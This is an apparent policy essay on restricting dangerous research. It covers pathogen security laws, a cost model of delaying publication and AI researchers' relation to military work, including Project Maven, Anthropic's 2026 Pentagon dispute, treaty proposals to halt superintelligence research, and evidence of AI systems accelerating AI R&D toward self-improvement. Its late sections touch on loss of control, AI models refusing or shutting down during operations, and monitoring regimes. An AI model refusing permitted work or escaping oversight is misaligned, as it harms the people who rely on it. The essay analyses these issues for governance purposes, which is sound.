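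Suspicion has also spread to subjects with little connection to weapons. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, describes a 2026 survey of 1,249 American policymakers and foreign policy experts. Only 28 per cent gave unconditional support to a research project with China, while 68 per cent supported the same project with Germany. The gap appeared in environmental science as well as robotics.

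In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) argues that the main advantage of American research has been its openness to foreign talent, and that recent policies have reduced that openness. The evidence supports him on the harm to American research, but it does not settle whether the restrictions were a mistake, because none of these studies measured how much the restrictions slowed Chinese weapons programmes.

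### The cost to people who build defences

Restrictions on pathogens show most directly how restriction affects defenders. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by telephone from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. No law forbade him to have them, so prosecutors convicted him only of wire fraud, for misleading the supplier. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes the official response, which Morse helped design and which required laboratories to register before they could send or receive listed pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI wanted a list of every laboratory that held anthrax. The available list was probably incomplete, because the rules covered transfers but not possession. Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that closed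 this gap and barred some people from handling the pathogens.

A team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. The laws had made the research more expensive but had not stifled it, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010). In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman says $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 but only 3 afterwards. The cost per paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000.

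The laws may not explain the whole increase. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and some of the money paid for buildings and for newcomers who would take years to publish. Total output grew, and more organisations joined the field. But authors also came and went faster than in research on an unrestricted bacterium. This turnover matters if defensive work depends on tacit knowledge, because a vaccine laboratory, like a weapons laboratory, can lose its skills when experienced people leave.

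Morse cites a warning from the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such rules might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. The higher cost per paper gives this warning some support, but the extra money more than offset that cost, and little output seems to have been lost overall. A government that restricts pathogens can therefore still end up with more defensive research than before if it is willing to pay.

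### A simple model of delay

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how its cost compares with the harm it prevents. Suppose a government withholds a scientific result for *d* years. Each year this costs society *b* in lost benefits, and it lowers that year's chance of a disaster by *p*. The disaster would cost *H*. The total cost is then *d* × *b* and the expected benefit is *d* × *p* × *H*, so the net value of the delay is:

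*d* × (*pH* − *b*)

This is positive if *pH* is greater than *b*. The length of the delay multiplies the gain or loss but does not change its sign.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the result is worth $20 million a year and the disaster would cost $10 billion. Withholding the result then breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. A cut of 0.5 points prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so each year of delay gains $30 million on net. A cut of 0.1 points prevents an expected loss of only $10 million, so each year of delay loses $10 million on net.

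This formula oddly implies that if a one-year delay is worthwhile, the government should never release the result. A temporary delay makes sense only if something changes in the meantime, such as a defence becoming available.

Suppose publication also lets attackers use the result before anyone is ready, adding an expected loss of $100 million. A vaccine would remove that loss but takes four years to develop. Delaying publication by one or two years therefore only postpones the loss, while delaying it by four years avoids it. The table shows the net value of each delay in millions of dollars.

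| Length of delay | Risk falls by 0.5 points a year, no vaccine | Risk falls by 0.1 points a year, no vaccine | Risk falls by 0.1 points a year, vaccine ready after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +30 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 years | +60 | −20 | −20 |
| 4 years | +120 | −40 | +60 |
| 6 years | +180 | −60 | +40 |

With the vaccine, a delay that would otherwise waste money becomes worthwhile, but the delay has an optimal length. Ending it after two years is worse than never starting it, and continuing it past four years adds cost without adding protection.

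Software security already works much like this. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company first and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing the details. The company uses the time to write a fix. Without a fix, its customers would be just as exposed after the wait as before it.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that the loss ends when the delay does. That is roughly true for the inventors who built on secret wartime patents, since they caught up within a few years, but not for the firms that stayed out of their old fields until 1960 or the scientists whose relative output had not recovered by 1930. When a restriction drives people out of a field or breaks up working relationships, the loss is greater than *d* × *b*.

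The case for restriction also assumes that nobody else finds the result. If another group publishes it after two years, the protection and the delay to research both end, and the government has lost little by trying. But if a hostile state finds the result and keeps it secret, the restriction no longer protects against that state and still slows research. The government may not find this out for years.

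*p* can even be negative. If defenders would gain more from a result than attackers would, as opponents of secrecy argued about the H5N1 papers, withholding it raises the risk and also costs money.

The largest uncertainty is usually about the disaster itself. If the anthrax rules caused the whole rise in cost, about $275,000 per paper, in a field that publishes 100 papers a year, they cost about $27 million a year. If an attack costs $1 billion, the rules are worthwhile if they prevent one about every 36 years. That is plausible but far from certain, since the man the FBI blamed for the 2001 letters was a vaccine researcher with authorised access to anthrax. If an attack costs $100 billion, the rules need to prevent only one in about 3,600 years, and no amount of data could show whether they do. Defenders of restriction can raise the estimated cost of an attack further by including the damage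 it would do to the field's reputation.

The model therefore shows only what supporters of a particular restriction have to believe, not whether the restriction is right. Someone who wants to withhold a result worth $20 million a year to prevent a $10 billion disaster has to believe that secrecy lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points.

### Speeding up protective technologies first

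If delay is useful mainly as time to build defences, governments could also try to build the defences faster. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive so that, for example, a vaccine exists before anyone can make the pathogen. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach called d/acc, which puts more weight on accelerating defence than on restriction.

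Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk. Low-enriched reactor fuel is a good example of a substitute. Since 1978 the United States has helped other countries convert research reactors from highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, to low-enriched fuel, which is unsuitable for one. Scientists could keep using their reactors for most purposes, so security improved with little disruption to research.

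The proposal suits redirection well because people who have built weapons know what a defence has to stop. A former biological weapons scientist could help test vaccines or detectors. Unfortunately, this is also the kind of civilian work that best preserves weapons skills.

Critics doubt that anyone can predict which technologies will turn out to be protective. Schrader was trying to protect crops from insects when he discovered tabun. Even a purely defensive technology can make an enemy feel less safe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Research on defences may also require creating the threat, since a laboratory cannot test a vaccine against an altered virus without making that virus.

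Defence may fail to keep up with attack. An attacker needs one pathogen, while a defender has to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. Companies have little reason to prepare for an attack that may never happen, so governments have to pay, and they tend to lose interest when nothing goes wrong.

These objections are stronger against plans to steer whole fields of science than against specific projects, such as better detectors or safer reactor fuel, whose effects are easier to foresee. The economic studies also suggest that money and rules can change what scientists work on, though not always in the direction a government would like. Wartime secrecy pushed firms out of certain fields without directing them toward others. Paying for defensive research should work better because the funder chooses the subject of the research.

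### When delay is worth having

Delaying publication makes most sense when a specific result could do great harm and few people need it for their ordinary work. Fermi's 1940 carbon measurement was close to an ideal case. The American physicists who needed it already had it, and although keeping it from Germany also misled the British, it did almost no other harm.

Withholding a result temporarily helps only if someone uses the time to build a defence. A government that does this should be able to name the defence it is waiting for, the people who are building it and the date when they expect to finish. If it can't, it is in effect proposing permanent secrecy and should argue for that. Permanent secrecy can be justified for some knowledge, such as details of warhead design that have hardly any civilian use.

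The people building the defence need access to the result while it is restricted. During the Second World War, government contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on citations to their patents. Sharing is a likely reason, though he did not test this. Such managed access would probably prevent much of the harm secrecy does to innovation, if the people with access can be trusted.

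The case for delay is weakest when a restriction covers a whole country or nationality. Such restrictions cut scientists off from good research in every subject, and a state as large as China can replace most of what it loses. The seventh premise therefore holds only for narrow restrictions, unless the danger is very great.

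## Can AI researchers be steered away from weapons?

Soviet weapons scientists accepted foreign grants because their own government could no longer pay them properly. AI researchers have no such need, because private companies compete to hire them. Most have never worked on a weapon, although much of what they know would be useful to someone building one.

### How AI researchers differ from Soviet weapons scientists

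In 1991 funders knew roughly where to find Soviet weapons scientists, because the state employed them in several hundred institutes. AI has no separate weapons workforce like this. According to Stanford University's AI Index, 71 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry and 20 per cent in universities. In 2011 the two shares were about equal. Companies also produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024.

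These companies pay far more than any redirection programme could. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, and Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million over four years. The standard pay scale for American civil servants tops out just under $200,000 a year, and the Moscow science centre spent about $11,000 per participant in total.

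The market therefore already does part of what the redirection programmes tried to do, by offering people with militarily useful skills well-paid civilian jobs. But the fifth premise, that civilian work does not maintain weapons skills, is almost completely false for AI. An AI engineer who spends ten years on civilian models becomes more useful to an army, and can switch to a military project without leaving their workplace.

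An army can also use researchers' work without their involvement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two military language models, Defense Llama in the United States and ChatBIT in China. Both are adapted from Llama, whose weights Meta had published, so the people who trained Llama did not have to join either project or even know about it. Researchers also can't decide to leave military work if they don't know they are doing it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military programmes recruit civilian researchers, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out, and give the example of university scientists who find that a defence-funded laboratory has absorbed their programme.

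### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. Google was one of the contractors. When its staff found out, about 4,000 of them signed a letter in the spring of 2018 asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, which expired the following March. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. But it said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

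Around the same time, nine respected engineers at Google refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for classified contracts, but managers postponed it. The nine may have had as much effect on Google's military business as the thousands who signed the letter, because the company could not easily replace them.

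The protest may have delayed Maven, but the project continued without Google. The data analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and by 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had risen to nearly $1.3 billion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Maven among the American systems already in service.

For a few years, the protest had a larger effect on Google's own work. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a later cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, defended the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership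 in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million to develop advanced AI for national security.

Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Employees had won it when the company could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, and the pledge did not bind later managers.

### Pledges on autonomous weapons

AI researchers have also made their own promises. In 2015 thousands of them signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018 more than 160 organisations and 2,400 people pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included Hassabis and the other two founders of DeepMind.

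Most of these people gave up very little by signing, because few of them worked on weapons or had been asked to. The same selection problem makes the grants to Soviet scientists hard to judge, because those who accept such an offer may be those who least needed it. The pledge also covered only weapons that kill without a human decision, so a signer could still work on Maven, where software marked objects in a video and people decided what to do about them. No army is known to have abandoned an autonomous weapon because of the pledge.

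A boycott with a specific target achieved more. In early 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Unlike an arms company, KAIST depended on foreign colleagues, and its president gave that assurance within days. The researchers then called off the boycott. The centre stayed open and continued its military work, but on narrower terms.

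Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed American AI professionals for Georgetown University in 2019 and found that few would refuse all Pentagon projects. Their willingness depended on what the project was for. A movement to keep researchers out of weapons can therefore probably count on wide support for opposing some projects, but much less for opposing defence work in general.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

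In 2026 Anthropic itself, rather than its staff, tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with its AI. The company had offered its Claude models to American defence agencies through Palantir since November 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then failed to agree on permitted uses. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

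In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions on these uses could compromise military operations.

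The courts have so far disagreed with each other:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.
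- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

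The petition was still pending on 20 November. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

As with Maven, another firm took the work. Within a day of the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic breaking down, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those terms hold, Anthropic's demands may have influenced the work even though Anthropic lost the business. Outsiders cannot check whether they hold, because the networks are classified. OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement, saying the company had not given enough thought to surveillance and the use of force.

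The dispute bears on the fourth premise, that government and circumstances let the change last. Anthropic was rich, had good lawyers and asked for only two exceptions, yet it has spent most of a year in court, with one victory and one defeat. A single researcher who objects to a project can find another job and so risks much less, but also has much less influence over what the army does.

### Staff who leave the frontier laboratories

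In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in their race to build models that can improve themselves (BNN Bloomberg, *'They're playing with our lives'*, 2026). Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a little earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

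On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, called on others to follow. His open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), is about losing control of AI in general and hardly mentions weapons, but it is the attempt to move experts that most resembles the Soviet programmes. Bengio grants that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model.

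Bengio also offers researchers other work through LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That would pay about 130 people for one year at the average value of OpenAI's stock awards, or for five years at $300,000 a year, with nothing left for computers. He says he has a plan to raise billions more. For now, the money is enough to run a good research institute, but not to employ a large share of the staff at the leading companies.

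None of these departures is known to have stopped a project. Benton's is the clearest case of a researcher changing the kind of work he did, since he took his knowledge of AI safety from a company that builds models to an organisation that checks them. If researchers followed Bengio's advice and left, the colleagues who stayed would be those who worry less about safety, so the companies might become slightly slower and noticeably less careful. Bengio does not really answer this objection in his letter, except to say he doubts that the careful people have much influence where they are.

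### Refusing military work or taking part in it

Researchers who favour working with the armed forces expect armies to adopt AI whatever civilians think, and to adopt it badly without help. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and commanders who follow faulty advice from planning software. An expert who catches the targeting error may save the people in the misidentified vehicle. Self-defence is another argument for working with the armed forces, and it is especially strong in Ukraine, where both sides use AI in drones.

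The case against AI researchers working on weapons is that an expert who makes a targeting system reliable also makes it more attractive to use. Uncertainty about what AI weapons can do has already led rival states to invest heavily in them, and each state's improvements give the others a reason to catch up. Researchers also lose control of their work once a project becomes classified. They may join to build a defensive tool and never learn that another team has adapted it for another purpose.

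Much of this disagreement depends on whether a researcher who refuses would be replaced, and by whom. Maven suggests that the Pentagon can replace a whole company, given time. The case of Google's nine engineers suggests that a few people with scarce skills can delay a project. The disagreement also depends on whether insiders can change what gets built. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, since it was punished for insisting on limits, but OpenAI's account of its contract suggests that some limits survived. People who accept military work to influence it would be wise to settle the permitted uses before they start.

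### Treaties that would restrict AI research

Some researchers want governments to restrict research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. These proposals are not aimed at weapons, but they would end the work AI researchers were trained for, roughly as the Soviet collapse did for weapons scientists.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed slowing research so that superintelligence does not arrive before 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would restrict research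 that makes general AI models more capable, but allow safe and useful specialised models. The restrictions would last until, for example, researchers had spent years solving AI safety problems.

A related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spells out what a ban would mean for scientists. Under *Article VIII*, governments promise not to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. That clause mentions funding only to forbid it. *Article IX* requires penalties strong enough to deter people and suggests that international officials interview former researchers and monitor their employment and whereabouts.

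| | Aid to Soviet weapons scientists | Proposed limits on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Scientists who apply for a grant | Everyone with the relevant skills |
| Main method | Payment for other research | Prohibition and penalties |
| What happens to the old work | It may continue alongside the grant | It becomes illegal |
| How officials learn where people are | Applicants name their team and describe its experience | Interviews and monitoring |

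Payment and prohibition would work better together than separately. Soviet scientists gave foreign officials their names because they wanted the money, whereas AI researchers who expect only surveillance would have good reason to hide or emigrate. A ban would also create a danger that Western governments feared in 1991 but that does not exist now. Thousands of people would have rare and dangerous skills and no legal way to use them, and a state outside the agreement could offer them work.

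A group of rich countries could afford to support these researchers. MIRI's draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, so the group may be no larger than the 30,000 to 75,000 senior Soviet weapons scientists. Supporting 10,000 of them at $300,000 a year would cost $3 billion a year, nearly four times what the Moscow centre spent on projects up to 2007. The researchers would earn much less than before, but their old salaries would no longer be on offer. AI safety would be the obvious work to fund, because progress on it is one of the conditions for lifting the ban. That work would also keep their skills fresh, which would make the monitoring more important.

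The proposals face serious objections about verification. Aaron Scher, who helped to draft the MIRI agreement, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) that it would be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 broad ways to check compliance, but leaves open where the boundary of forbidden research should lie, which inspectors would need to know before they could use any of them. The long list is still useful, because one method may catch a cheat who evades another.

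Rivalry between states is a more basic obstacle. The MIRI draft admits that its methods for finding secret violations would not prevent open ones, so a powerful state could announce that it was leaving. It also accepts that the agreement would give up some useful AI, end the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. Bengio describes the usual argument in Washington, that China must not be the first to build AI that improves itself, and rejects it because neither country is prepared to build such a system safely. But he recalls that the 1946 American plan to put atomic weapons under international control collapsed within a year because neither side would stop first.

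### When AI systems do the research

The second premise is that people hold the scarce ingredient. In AI research this is changing quickly, because AI systems do a growing share of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence from inside a company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

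These figures are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

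If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI assistance alone multiplies the pace by about 1.8. If the pace is also proportional to the number of researchers, a company could lose about 44 per cent of them and still move as fast as it did without AI. But each departure would remove 1.8 times as much progress as before, because each researcher gets more done with AI. Persuading a researcher to leave therefore has more effect while AI is an assistant, but no effect once AI can work without researchers.

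How soon that happens is in dispute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks graded by how long people take to finish them. METR's original chart of such results showed that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The new version adds much longer tasks and shows some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR found no clear bottleneck. However, the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted, so readers cannot check it.

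In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) replies that benchmarks exaggerate what models do in real work. He compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than a test, so Naam is probably right that the charts overstate how independently models can work today. His comparison is weaker evidence of how long the gap will last.

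AI research still needs people most for their judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. If judgement remains the bottleneck, the people worth redirecting are the few senior researchers who decide what to try, who would be easy to identify but extremely expensive to hire.

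The models do not need to get that far to be used for weapons. An army that wants to adapt an existing model needs competent engineers, and the rocket developers in Yemen had already used Claude in place of some of their engineers.

### Chips and access to models

If people are becoming less of a constraint, governments could control computing hardware instead. MIRI takes this approach because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Most advanced AI chips come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on ASML's lithography machines. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that governments would gather large clusters of chips into monitored sites, track the chip supply chain and check what the chips are used for.

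Chips, like uranium, have advantages for arms control over expertise, which researchers can take with them to a new job or country. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, and inspectors can count them. But better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model on fewer chips, so the MIRI draft also restricts research.

Controlling access to models is the other option. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a customer, block a request or close an account, as Anthropic did with the Yemeni developers. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data.

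| Measure | Against a major power's army | Against a small state or armed group |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting researchers | Weak, since the army can hire others or use existing models | Helps where engineers are scarce, but less as AI replaces them |
| Controlling chips | Works only if major powers agree to limit themselves | Can prevent the training of a large model, but not the use of a published one |
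| Controlling access to models | Works until another company accepts the contract | Works for models that companies host, but not for published weights |

Controls on chips would probably do more than redirection to slow the most capable general models, because few factories make the chips and many engineers can build the models. They would do much less to restrict the weapons that worried Google's staff and the signatories of the 2018 pledge. Software that recognises a vehicle in a video needs far less computing power than a leading language model, and a drone can carry the chip that runs it. Any limit loose enough to allow useful civilian AI would also allow that software.
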